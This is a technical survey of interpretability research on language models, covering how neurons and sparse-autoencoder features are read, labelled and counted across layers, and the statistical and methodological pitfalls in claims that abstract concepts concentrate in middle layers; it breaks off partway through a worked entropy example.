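### Reading a neuron from its strongest examples

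To find what a neuron responds to, researchers usually run the model over a large collection of text, record the neuron's activation at every token, and read the few dozen excerpts where the activation is highest. If most of these excerpts mention ships, the researchers label the neuron "ships".

If the collection has 10 million tokens and the neuron is active on 1% of them, it fires 100,000 times. The top 20 excerpts cover 0.02% of those firings. The other 99.98% could be weaker responses to ships or responses to something else.

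A neuron's apparent theme also depends on the text used to test it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues collected the sentences that most strongly activated the same BERT neurons in several datasets. Within one dataset the sentences often had an obvious theme, but the theme tended to change with the dataset. The same happened with directions that combined many neurons. This is partly because each dataset covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences, which limits what the top sentences can be.

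Top examples also show only a neuron's inputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron activates does not mention John. Whether the neuron counts as abstract depends on whether one looks at its inputs, which seem unrelated, or its output, which is about as close to a single token as possible.

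### Layer counts from 2021 to 2024

The best-known count is in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021) by Geva, Schuster and colleagues. They studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles and picked 10 neurons at random from each layer, 160 of the model's 65,536. Annotators read the 25 training passages that most activated each neuron and noted every pattern that recurred in at least three of them. They called a pattern shallow if the passages shared wording, for example by ending in "substitutes", and semantic if they shared a subject, such as television shows.

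Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones were more common in layers 10 to 16. A check that needed no annotators gave a consistent result. Deleting the last word of a passage changed the activations more in the lower layers than in the upper ones.

This supports the early part of the common account, but the semantic zone begins at about 60% of the depth and runs to the last layer. As in the early research on BERT, if "abstract" means semantic, abstract patterns appear near the top. The exact boundary is uncertain, partly because ten neurons per layer is a small sample. The annotators also found 3.6 patterns per neuron on average, so these are counts of patterns, not of neurons with one meaning each. "Ends with a time range" counted as semantic, though few people would call that an abstract concept. All the passages came from Wikipedia, so the problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues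 described also applies here.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) started from concepts instead of neurons. They chose more than 100 features in ten categories and trained probes to detect them in seven Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each probe could use only $k$ neurons, so if a probe with $k = 1$ does well, a single neuron carries the feature. In early layers, the models represented many features, such as compound words, with combinations of neurons that each responded to several things. In middle layers, single neurons seemed to specialise in properties of the wider text, such as whether it was in French.

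Of these neuron studies, this one fits the "abstract middle" best. But it covered only a predefined list of features, so it cannot show what share of a layer's neurons are abstract. Also, a neuron that responds to French counts as abstract on only some of the measures described earlier.

Neurons that never fire complicate the calculation of such shares. In *Neurons in Large Language Models: Dead, N-gram, Positional*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These models use an activation function that outputs exactly zero for negative inputs, so researchers can look for "dead" neurons, which never fire on a large and varied collection of text. Dead neurons were concentrated in the first half of the network and made up more than 70% of some layers in the 66-billion-parameter model. Many of the live neurons in those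 early layers responded to particular tokens or short sequences of tokens (n-grams), and their updates also removed information about the token that triggered them. Others, called positional neurons, fired according to a token's position in the text, regardless of content.

When 70% of a layer's neurons are dead, abstract neurons make up more than three times as large a share of the live neurons as of all neurons. Researchers therefore have to state whether their percentages include dead neurons. Otherwise, a layer can seem to have few abstract neurons only because many of its neurons are unused.

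A neuron's label means more if the same neuron appears again when training starts from different random weights. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared models from five training runs by correlating the activations of their neurons over 100 million tokens. Only 4.16% of neurons in GPT-2 small, 1.23% in GPT-2 medium and 1.26% in Pythia-160M were universal, meaning that they had a close counterpart in the other runs. Many of these neurons had clear interpretations. Those for single tokens were mostly in early layers, and the later layers showed the same shift from token-promoting to token-suppressing neurons that *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* reports. This pattern across layers describes only a small minority of neurons, which were selected partly for being regular.

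Even in the first layer, some neurons respond to the surrounding text. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) found such neurons in GPT-2 small, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The method relies on attention heads whose attention is spread widely and depends little on content. Their combined output is approximately a linear summary of the nearby text, so the model's weights show which kinds of context each neuron responds to. One attention step is evidently enough for a neuron to respond to a property of a whole passage.

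### Scoring explanations in GPT-2 XL

Annotators cannot read examples for every neuron in a model. OpenAI automated the job in 2023 and applied it to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 307,200 neurons in 48 layers. *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, describes the method. GPT-4 reads excerpts with a neuron's activations and writes a short explanation of the neuron. It then uses only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other excerpts. The explanation's score is based on the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

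The average score was 0.151 when half of the test excerpts were those that activated the neuron most strongly and half were random, and 0.037 when all were random. On the first test, 5,203 neurons (1.7%) scored above 0.7, the level at which an explanation accounts for about half of the variance, compared with only 732 on the second. The difference gives some idea of how much a description's score can depend on the neuron's top examples.

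Scores generally fell in later layers. Later neurons may respond to more abstract things, which are harder to describe in a sentence. It is equally possible that each one responds to a larger number of unrelated things, or that the explainer is better at spotting repeated words than subtle contexts. OpenAI acknowledged that some neurons might have many meanings and others a single meaning that people have no word for, and a low score could result from either.

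### The case for clean neurons

Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed the pessimistic reading in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026. He argues that most neurons have one main meaning and that researchers mistook the effects of poor tools for disorder in the networks. He thinks neurons acquire apparently unrelated meanings through "recursive generalization", in which a neuron picks up new meanings during training that are related to its earlier ones. His example is a neuron that detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

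The Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, working with modern AI tools, now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have just one main meaning. The essay also gives a preliminary estimate for the much larger Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles".

| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
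| Units | All 307,200 neurons | 500 random neurons | Neuron poles |
| A unit counts if | one explanation predicts its activations with a score above 0.7 | it has just one main meaning | it has one main job, often with small related offshoots |
| Share | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

A neuron can easily meet the later criterion and fail the earlier one. For example, over 100 tokens, a neuron might have an activation of 10 on two mentions of the Titanic, 4 on forty words about other ships and voyages, and 0 on the rest. Most people would agree that it has one main meaning with a related offshoot. But the explanation "mentions of the Titanic" predicts only the two peaks, so its correlation with the actual activations is just 0.52. The rise from 1.7% to 70% therefore doesn't measure how much explanations have improved. The rise from 1.7% to 90% is an even worse measure, because the model and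 the unit of counting also changed. A neuron with one meaning for each sign of its activation would count as two clean poles. The blogger thezvi, who considers the work good but overstated in places, also warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable.

Cammarata acknowledges much of this. He says the share depends on how far into the weak activations one looks and on what one counts as a single thing, and he advises against relying too much on the number.

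Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects to the looseness itself. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought several of the essay's examples still looked like neurons with multiple meanings. The Hindustan Times adds that he worries about understanding a neuron only partially, because one that looks harmless could have a different role in combination with others.

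The objection about looseness is hard to dismiss, because a broad enough description can fit almost any set of examples. A fair test is whether the description predicts anything. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since almost any mention of the right topic would be enough. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from the description, which undid 73% of the restorable damage caused by removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, meaning that they have several unrelated meanings. They justify setting weak activations aside by showing that switching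 off the weakest 92.2% raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9%.

That figure does not apply to small models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports the share of neurons that each of 23 open models had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, although the number of neurons needed grew about twentyfold. So the weak activations that a description based on top examples leaves out probably matter more in the models considered here than in the one Tigges and colleagues studied.

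Other work supports using neurons as units of analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, which had largely replaced neurons.

### Whether the new count gives a depth profile

The 70% is a single share for the whole sample, and as such it is fairly precise, with a standard error of about 2 points. Spread evenly over 48 layers, though, 500 neurons come to about 10 per layer, and the standard error for each layer is

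$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{10.4}} \approx 0.14$$

or 14 points. A layer with a true share of 70% could easily show 50% or 90%. Grouping the layers into thirds would help, since each third would have about 167 neurons and a difference of 10 points between two of them would be just about detectable. The Qwen3-32B percentages are likewise totals for the whole model, in which very different layers could average out.

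Even a larger sample would not show how abstract the neurons are, because a neuron can have one meaning without that meaning being abstract. The "diy" neuron has one main meaning, and so does the essay's neuron for the righteous feeling when a bargain purchase outperforms the expensive alternative. An audit could find that 70% of neurons are clean in every layer, whether or not what they respond to shifts from word pieces in early layers to social situations in later ones.

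Testing the common account would require sorting the neurons by abstractness, on a stated measure, as well as by cleanness. Reducing the standard error to 5 percentage points in each layer would take about 84 neurons per layer, or roughly 4,000 for GPT-2 XL. OpenAI has published explanations for every neuron in the model, so every layer has candidates, but the vast majority of those explanations score poorly.

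## Counts of dictionary features in each layer

The entries in a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) dictionary, called features, are directions that training found in a layer's activations. They may be closer to the concepts the layer represents than neurons are, since neurons are units set by the model's architecture. A feature census counts these features in each layer. Researchers take an SAE for each layer, discard the features that never fire, and sample from the rest. A person or a language model describes each sampled feature. The researchers then sort the descriptions into kinds, such as token-level and abstract, and divide the number of each kind by a total.

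A count of dictionary features might show that abstract features make up 20% of layer 2 and 45% of layer 7. These percentages depend on choices made at every step of the count, as well as on the model. Choices that affect all layers equally don't undermine a claim about depth, but many choices affect some layers more than others and can produce a trend across layers by themselves.

### What enters the count

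How to interpret a feature count depends first on the hook point, the place in the model where activations are read. A count in the residual stream shows which features are present at a layer, while a count in the attention or feed-forward output comes closer to showing where the model writes a concept.

The dictionary may also fit some layers better than others. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on three of the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model much larger than those considered here. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer has many separate feed-forward networks (128 in this case) and uses only some of them (eight) for each token. All three dictionaries had about a million entries. They failed to reconstruct 12.6% of the variance at layer 4, 25.1% at layer 30 and 7.6% at layer 46. Earlier work had also found middle layers harder to reconstruct.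 A count of features at layer 30 would therefore miss more of the activations than a count near either end. If the missing part consists mostly of rare, complicated features, the middle layers will look less abstract than they are.

Researchers call a dictionary entry dead if it never fires, so whether an entry counts as dead depends on how much text they run. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) counted an entry as dead if it had not fired during the last 10 million tokens of training. Zhuo and colleagues ran 1.5 billion tokens and found that every entry in all three dictionaries fired at least once. A feature for a rare disease that fires once in 100 million tokens would usually be counted as dead after 10 million tokens, but would almost certainly fire within 1.5 billion.

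A larger dictionary doesn't always have more live features. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) tested several dictionary sizes on Pythia-12B, using an SAE that let only one entry fire per text. With 256 entries, 170 fired at some point during training. With 512 entries, 211 did, but with 1,024, only 122 did. This design is extreme, but the results show why a count of features, like a count of neurons, has to state whether its percentages include dead ones.

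### Splitting and absorption

Even the live entries do not correspond one-to-one with concepts. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several specific ones. For example, a single entry for punctuation in a small dictionary might become separate entries for commas, full stops and question marks in a larger one.

Suppose two layers represent the same 100 token-level concepts and 100 abstract ones, but the SAE for the earlier layer splits each token-level concept into three entries. Abstract entries then make up 100 of 400 in the earlier layer (25%) and 100 of 200 in the later one (50%). The abstract share doubles with depth because of the splitting alone.

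There is some reason to expect this if every layer gets a dictionary of the same size. Before the first block of GPT-2 small, the vector at a position depends only on the token and its place in the text. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, about twice the 24,576 entries in each dictionary Cho and colleagues analysed. An SAE there could use every entry for a different token and still leave thousands of tokens without one. Later layers mix in context, so the same number of entries has to cover more kinds of information.

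Absorption makes general features incomplete. Suppose a layer represents "animal" with the direction $a$ and adds a direction $d$ when the animal is a dog. An SAE can rebuild the vector for "dog" in two ways:

$$a + d = 1 \cdot a + 1 \cdot d \qquad \text{or} \qquad a + d = 1 \cdot (a + d)$$

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can represent a dog with two active entries, "dog" and "animal", or with a single "dog" entry that already includes the animal direction. SAE training favours few active entries, so it can produce the second solution. The "animal" entry then fires on badgers and herons but not on dogs. Someone who reads its examples will see a feature with odd gaps and may label it "wild animals" or give up on labelling it.

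With absorption, the layer still represents the general concept, but the feature count misses it. This undercount is probably largest where common, specific features are strongest. If they are strongest in early layers, absorption would make general concepts seem to appear later than they do. The size of this effect probably depends on the dictionary as well as the layer.

### One layer, several dictionaries

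In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) illustrate how dictionary size affects the features found in a given layer, working mainly on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. In one test, they presented each vocabulary token on its own after a beginning-of-text marker and recorded which features fired strongly. In small dictionaries, features responded to many different tokens. As the dictionaries grew, each feature responded to fewer tokens, until many represented specific ones. Because of this splitting, a census with a larger dictionary will tend to find more token-level features in the same layer.

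In a public set of SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small, 76% of the layer-8 features fired for at least one token presented alone. Such features can also respond to other text. For example, a feature for grief could fire on the word "grief" alone and also on a description of a funeral that never uses the word. Dooms and Wilhelm also tested whether single tokens could predict what activates a feature. Among those 76% of features, the prediction matched the top token for 39% and at least one token for 66%, or about 30% and 50% of the whole dictionary.

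In layer 8, 76% of features fired for at least one lone token, and the remaining 24% did not fire for any. A minority of the layer's features also did not respond to any of 212,000 common sequences of up to six tokens, and these showed more interesting semantic behaviour on inspection. So layer 8, at about 70% of the depth, contains both token-level and more abstract features. Whether it has more abstract features than layer 3 or layer 11 cannot be determined from the 76% alone.

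Dooms and Wilhelm think that many token-level features reflect the SAE's training data more than the model. Short, common word sequences occur millions of times as often as an arbitrary sequence, so an SAE reduces its error most by reconstructing those. Their remedy is a lookup table with one learned vector per token. The table supplies a basic reconstruction, and the dictionary entries only have to add what the context changes. In SAEs of this kind, fewer than 5% of features fired strongly on any lone token. (The 76% has no stated strength requirement, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.)

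They also graded 20 features from each of five SAEs for complexity, from 1 (a single token) to 5 (deep semantics), without knowing which SAE each feature came from.

| SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small | Mean complexity |
|---|---|
| Standard | 1.1 |
| Top-k (keeps only the k strongest entries) | 1.7 |
| Public dictionary | 2.5 |
| Standard, with token table | 2.9 |
| Top-k, with token table | 3.0 |

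The samples are small, and Dooms and Wilhelm call the scores preliminary, but the average score changes by almost two points on a five-point scale within the same layer. Using one type of SAE to count features in every layer removes the most obvious part of this problem, but not all of it, because token reconstruction may take up a different share of the dictionary at each layer.

### Labels and the labeller's expectations

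An automatic label depends on which examples the labeller sees. Zhuo and colleagues noticed that a feature's strongest examples were often nearly alike, which biased the labeller towards their shared literal wording. They therefore gave it the five strongest examples and five chosen at random from the other texts that activate the feature. A count based only on the strongest examples will probably overstate the number of token-level features. The error may be largest in layers where features respond to varied wording, because a few near-identical examples misrepresent those features most.

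The labeller, GPT-5.5, also received the ten tokens that the feature promotes most, the ten it suppresses most, and information about its layer. This information included the expectation that shallow layers tend to have surface features, such as particular words and local syntax; middle layers tend to have abstract ones, such as discourse patterns and reasoning states; and deep layers tend to have features that push the model towards particular outputs. Zhuo and colleagues describe this expectation as a tiebreaker and told the labeller to override it when the other evidence was stronger.

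This is defensible for their purpose, which was to find out what each expert in the mixture does. They report labels only for layer 30 and claim no trend in them across layers. But nobody could use labels from this prompt to test whether abstract features are concentrated in the middle, because the prompt already contains the answer.

A tiebreaker can have a large effect. Suppose that in every layer 35% of features are clearly surface features, 35% are clearly abstract, and the other 30% are ambiguous. If the labeller settles all the ambiguous cases by depth, the census reads:

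| | Shallow | Middle | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 65% | 35% | 35% |
| Abstract | 35% | 65% | 35% |
| Output | 0% | 0% | 30% |

This is the common account of the layers, but here it comes from three layers that do not differ. The share of ambiguous cases may well be high where it matters most. According to Zhuo and colleagues, neither the examples nor the promoted tokens are usually conclusive for abstract features in the middle layers.

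Leaving the layer number out of the prompt would help but may not be enough. The three-stage account appears in many papers, so a language model may have learned it in training. The promoted tokens can also reveal the layer, because they are often noisier in early layers. A safer design would withhold the tokens too, or mix features from all layers and check whether the labeller can predict each feature's layer.

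Researchers usually verify labels much as OpenAI scored its neuron explanations, by how well they predict activity on new texts. Sawmya and colleagues used five texts that activated the feature and five that did not, and kept labels with an F1 score above 0.9. (F1 combines the share of predicted firings that are real with the share of real firings that the label predicts.) With ten texts, a label passes only if it makes no mistake or wrongly predicts a single firing. That sounds strict, but a label with an 80% chance of being right on each text still passes with probability

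$$0.8^{10} + 5 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^{9} \approx 0.24$$

When hundreds of features need labels, some of the labels will be mediocre. Even an accurate label doesn't necessarily show that the model learned anything, since SAEs trained on networks with random weights also yield features that labellers can describe.

Sorting the labels adds further errors. Sawmya and colleagues assigned a feature to a school subject if numerical representations of the feature's label and the subject's name had a cosine similarity of at least 0.3. They counted the feature "Natural Phenomena and Processes" under biology, chemistry and physics, and "Free Radicals and Psychoanalysis" under chemistry. These errors matter more when a layer's features are vague than when most are of one obvious kind.

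### Attention features in GPT-2 small

Among small models, some of the best support for the common account comes from attention. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE for the attention step of each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. They placed the outputs of a layer's 12 heads side by side in one long vector, so each feature's direction $d_i$ consists of 12 segments, one per head. The relative length of a segment shows how much head $k$ contributes to feature $i$:

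$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\|d_{i,k}\|}{\sum_{j} \|d_{i,j}\|}$$

For each of the 144 heads, Krzyzanowski manually inspected the ten features with the highest $h_{i,k}$, using text examples and information about how each feature affects the output.

In layers 0 to 3, most features were for single tokens or pairs of tokens, though a few tracked wider context. Layers 4 to 9 had features for grammatical and semantic groups, such as families of related verbs, and the later layers in this range had features for phrases about reasoning, time and distance. Layers 10 and 11 still had some complex features, including ones for counterfactual statements, but the last layer mainly had features for grammatical adjustments and common word pairs.

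Because the SAEs take the output of the attention step as input, these features are better evidence of where concepts are written into the residual stream than counts of features in the stream itself. However, the "middle" spans layers 4 to 9, which make up half the network and extend to 83% of its depth.

Kissane and colleagues also give a qualitative description, without a count or an abstractness score, so it is hard to say how steep the rise is or whether layer 5 differs from layer 8. Anyone who inspects features head by head presumably knows which layer they come from, and that knowledge could act much like the tiebreaker in the labelling prompt. Selecting the features most specific to one head also makes the sample less likely to include features that several heads build together.

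The denominator matters because the share of live features that can be interpreted varies by layer. In a separate check of 30 random live features per layer, Kissane and colleagues could interpret an average of 90% in layers 0 to 3, 77% in layers 4 to 9 and 72% in layers 10 and 11. The share was 97% in layer 4 and 60% in layer 8. With 30 features, a share of 60% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so differences between neighbouring layers are often noise, but the gap between layers 4 and 8 is too large to be noise.

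Suppose that 40% of the interpretable features in both layer 4 and layer 8 are abstract. The abstract share of interpretable features would then be the same in both layers, but the abstract share of all live features would fall from 39% in layer 4 to 24% in layer 8. The true share could even rise, if many of the features that nobody could interpret respond to something abstract that is hard to put into words.

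### Language features in Llama-3.2-1B

Features can be counted by type without labels if firing rates define the types. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, did this with texts in 15 languages. They used SAEs with about 131,000 entries each on the feed-forward output of every layer of Llama-3.2-1B. They considered only features that, in at least one language, fired on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples. A feature counted as specific to the language in which it fired most often if its firing rate in every other language was less than half as high.

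A feature that fires on 40% of French tokens and 15% of Italian tokens is therefore specific to French. If it fires on 25% of Italian tokens instead, French and Italian share it.

Of about two million features, 540 (one in 3,900) were specific to one language. Most of these were in the middle to late layers, as were the features shared by two to eight languages. Features shared by nine to 15 languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers. Andrylie and colleagues found a similar concentration of language-specific features in Gemma 2.

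Which layers contain the abstract features in these counts depends on how abstractness is measured. If it means responding to the same content in different languages, the abstract features are in the early to middle layers. If it means distance from token identity, features such as one for "this is French" count as abstract, and these are in the middle to late layers. Neither measure places the abstract features only in the middle.

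Andrylie and colleagues interpret the pattern as support for a view from earlier research that early layers convert text into language-independent representations, middle layers process these, and late layers translate them back. The late features fit this view well. The early ones are harder to interpret because the 10% rule excludes nearly everything that people would call a concept. Features for negation, credibility or a particular French word will rarely be active on a tenth of all tokens. The remaining features may include ones for punctuation, position or general sentence structure, which many languages share even when the meaning differs. The result is therefore good evidence about very frequent features but weak evidence about concepts in general.

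For example, one automatic label describes an English feature in the last layer as responding to structural elements of formal writing, such as numbers, dates and conjunctions. The feature may be specific to English, but its label does not mention English.

### School subjects and missing nouns

Sawmya and colleagues report a pattern that would contradict the common account. They ran exam questions through Pythia-12B, which has 36 layers, and tracked features for nine subjects, including physics, history and law. Most subjects' features fired strongly in the first three layers, almost stopped firing in the middle layers, and fired again in the last layer. The layer where this drop occurred varied by subject, and philosophy features still fired weakly until about layer 11.

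The model may still represent physics between layers 4 and 35, where the SAE features for physics were inactive. Sawmya and colleagues tested whether a feature was active at different depths by applying SAEs trained at one layer to the activations of others. If the direction for physics rotates after layer 3, an SAE trained on layer 2 will no longer detect it, even if a probe trained on layer 20 could identify the subject perfectly. Their comparison of whole activation vectors makes this rotation likely. It divides the network into layers 1 to 3, layers 4 to 35, and layer 36, which almost exactly matches where the physics features stop and resume.

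Sawmya and colleagues' comparison of model sizes has a similar weakness. In it, Pythia models with fewer than 200 million parameters activated under 5% of the concepts, while the 410-million-parameter model activated about 95%. The dictionary came from Pythia-12B, and they rotated each smaller model's activations to fit it. One of their two checks on the fit also improved sharply at 410 million parameters, so part of the jump may come from better alignment. The low counts are therefore weak evidence that most small models here have almost no features for school subjects.

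The token position at which researchers record activations can also produce a trend. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) looked for features that track how people understand nouns. They used 426 nouns in four groups: 110 related to the senses and movement, 102 to inner states, 102 to social life, and 112 abstract ones. A language model wrote ten riddle-like sentences ending in each noun. The researchers then removed the noun and recorded Gemma-3-4B's features at the last remaining token, just before the model would produce the noun.

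Chlapanis and colleagues counted a feature if its median activation over a noun's sentences was above zero for at least one noun. There were few such features before layers 15 to 17, about 1,500 at layer 17, and about 3,500 from layer 24 onwards (the model has 34 layers). A stricter count, limited to features that responded to at least five nouns from one group, rose only slightly after layer 15, then stayed level until a sudden increase in the last layer. They suggest that features in the stricter count reflect the theme of the sentence, while the others reflect the choice of a particular word.

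The rise in the first count is expected, because the recording was made just before the noun. At that position, the early layers still mostly represent the text so far, and the next word becomes clear only in later layers. If the recording had been made at the noun itself, many features would probably have responded from the first layer on. The reported totals also do not separate abstract nouns from concrete ones, so they cannot show whether features for "justice" appear at a different depth from features for "table".

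### Counting a persistent feature once

A layer-by-layer count of features in the residual stream also includes the same features more than once. Suppose block 4 of a 12-layer model writes 100 abstract features, they stay in the stream for eight layers, and no other block writes any. The count is 100 abstract features in each of layers 4 to 11, or 800 in total. Block 4 wrote all of them, but abstract concepts appear to occupy most of the network.

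In Gemma-3-4B, about 3,500 features per layer over the last ten layers could mean 35,000 different features, or the same 3,500 appearing in each layer's dictionary. SAEs on the output of the attention or feed-forward step reduce this repeated counting, because features from earlier layers don't carry over automatically, but they don't eliminate it, because a later layer can write a concept that is already present.

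One remedy is to match each feature in one layer with the feature in the next layer that has the most similar direction, or the most correlated activations on the same text. Features without a good match count as new. Sawmya and colleagues cite a similar method by Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov for matching features across neighbouring layers.

The number of new features then depends on what counts as a good match. A best match with a cosine similarity of 0.8 is a carried-over feature if the threshold is 0.7 and a new one if it is 0.9. Gradual change is another difficulty. If a direction turns a little after each layer, so that neighbours have a similarity of 0.9 and every turn is in a fresh direction, then after seven steps the similarity to the original is only

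$$0.9^{7} \approx 0.48$$

Matching features between adjacent layers gives one feature that lasts eight layers, but comparing the first and last of those layers directly gives two different features. Splitting complicates the count further, because one feature in layer 4 may correspond to three in layer 5.

Lawson and colleagues avoided matching by training a single SAE on the residual stream of all layers, with each layer's vector as a separate training example. All layers then share one dictionary, so researchers can see which layers an entry fires at. Lawson and colleagues expected an entry to switch on at some layer for a given token and stay on in later layers.

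To measure this, they treated an entry's activations on a token as a distribution over layers. If $h_j(x_{t,\ell})$ is the activation of entry $j$ on token $t$ at layer $\ell$, then

$$P(L = \ell \mid t, j) = \frac{h_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} h_j(x_{t,\ell'})}$$

The variance of $L$ is zero if the entry fires at only one layer, and grows as its activity spreads out. An entry that always fires equally at layers 3 to 10 has a variance of 5.25, both on each token and when all tokens are pooled. Another entry fires only at layer 3 on half of its tokens and only at layer 9 on the other half. Its variance is zero on each token but 9 when the tokens are pooled. Both entries appear to persist across layers in the pooled data, but only the first does so on any one token.

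The typical dictionary entry fired at a wide range of layers over many tokens, but on any one token it tended to fire in a narrow range of layers, often just one. In eight models, including GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and five sizes of Pythia, the variance in the layer at which an individual entry fired, pooled over tokens, averaged 54 to 88% of the total variance over all entries. The variance on a single token was only about 1 to 10% of the pooled variance.

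A concept can persist across layers even when its dictionary entry does not, because its direction may rotate so that another entry takes over. Persistence may therefore be a bigger problem for concepts than it is for these entries. Lawson and colleagues tested for rotation by first applying the tuned lens, which translates each layer into a form closer to that of the final layer. Activity on a single token then spread out more across layers, as expected if rotation partly explained why entries did not persist, but the overall pattern remained similar. The tuned lens aligns layers to predict the next token, so it may leave concepts that matter little for that prediction misaligned.

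The SAE may also make persistent concepts seem to vanish, because it keeps only the 32 strongest entries at each layer. Residual stream vectors generally get longer with depth, and Lawson and colleagues rescaled them before encoding. A contribution of constant size therefore shrinks relative to the rest and can drop out of the top 32 while it is still in the stream. The reconstruction also missed more of the variance for Gemma-2-2B (21%) than for GPT-2 small (9%). These results make it doubtful that most dictionary entries simply persist for eight layers, but they are shares of variance and can't be converted into numbers of new, carried-over and changed features.

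A crosscoder comes closer to providing such numbers. It reads a token's activations at several layers together, computes one activation strength per feature, and uses a separate direction at each layer to reconstruct them:

$$f = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\ell} W_{\text{enc}}^{(\ell)} h^{(\ell)} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{h}^{(\ell)} = W_{\text{dec}}^{(\ell)} f + b_{\text{dec}}^{(\ell)}$$

If a feature's reconstruction direction has almost no length at layers 0 to 2 and a substantial length at layers 3 to 10, the census counts it as one feature that begins at layer 3. It is still counted as the same feature if its direction rotates between layers 3 and 10, although an ordinary SAE could count it as two.

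The drawback is that each feature has only one strength per token. Lawson and colleagues first tried a closely related design, which joins the activations of all layers into one long vector, but abandoned it because a single strength cannot show how a feature's activity on a token changes from layer to layer. They also doubted that it made sense to encode all layers jointly, because attention can greatly change the information at one position between the early and late layers.

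Cross-layer transcoders reconstruct what the feed-forward steps add instead of the accumulated stream. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and of every later one. If $f^{(k)}$ contains the features that read at layer $k$, the reconstruction at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{(\ell)} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{(k \to \ell)} f^{(k)} + b^{(\ell)}$$

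When layers 3 to 8 all reinforce the same concept, separate SAEs on each layer's output may find six features, whereas a cross-layer transcoder can use a single feature at layer 3. Counting the transcoder's features in each layer would therefore come closer to counting where concepts first enter the residual stream, but it could place some concepts too early. If layer 6 computes a concept from intermediate results, but the input to layer 3 is already enough to predict the result, the transcoder can assign the concept to layer 3 and skip the steps in between.

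## Tests of whether a feature is abstract

A feature with an abstract-sounding label may not be abstract, so counting abstract features by their labels can be unreliable. A label describes the texts in which a feature fires, but different properties of those texts could explain why it fires. For example, a language model might label a feature "reasoning" because it fires on worked solutions to mathematics problems. The feature may track the steps of an argument, or it may just detect "therefore" and "wait", which are more common in such solutions than elsewhere.

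Scoring a feature's label on new texts does not show whether the feature is abstract, because the new texts contain the same words. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compared label scores in Pythia-6.9B with how widely each feature's activity spread across different tokens. Single-token features were easy to explain, so labels can score well even for networks with random weights. Only the trained model also had features that fired on many different tokens and still matched their labels.

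### How much of the text a feature depends on

Lin, Sondhi and Qi, in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, propose a measure that needs no label. Let $z(T)$ be a feature's activation at position $T$ and $x_t$ the starting embedding of the token at position $t$. A small change $\delta$ to that embedding alters the activation by about $\frac{\partial z(T)}{\partial x_t} \cdot \delta$. If $\delta$ is random and equally likely to point in any direction, the average squared change is proportional to the squared length of the gradient:

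$$J(t) = \left\| \frac{\partial z(T)}{\partial x_t} \right\|^2$$

Dividing each $J(t)$ by the total gives every position a share of the influence. Feature nonlocality is the entropy of these shares, in bits:

$$p(t) = \frac{J(t)}{\sum_{t'} J(t')}, \qquad H = -\sum_{t} p(t) \log_2 p(t)$$

Take a text of four tokens. If the current token has a share of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, then

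$$H = -0.97 \log_2 0.97 - 3 \times 0.01 \log_2 0.01 \approx 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24 \text{ bits}$$

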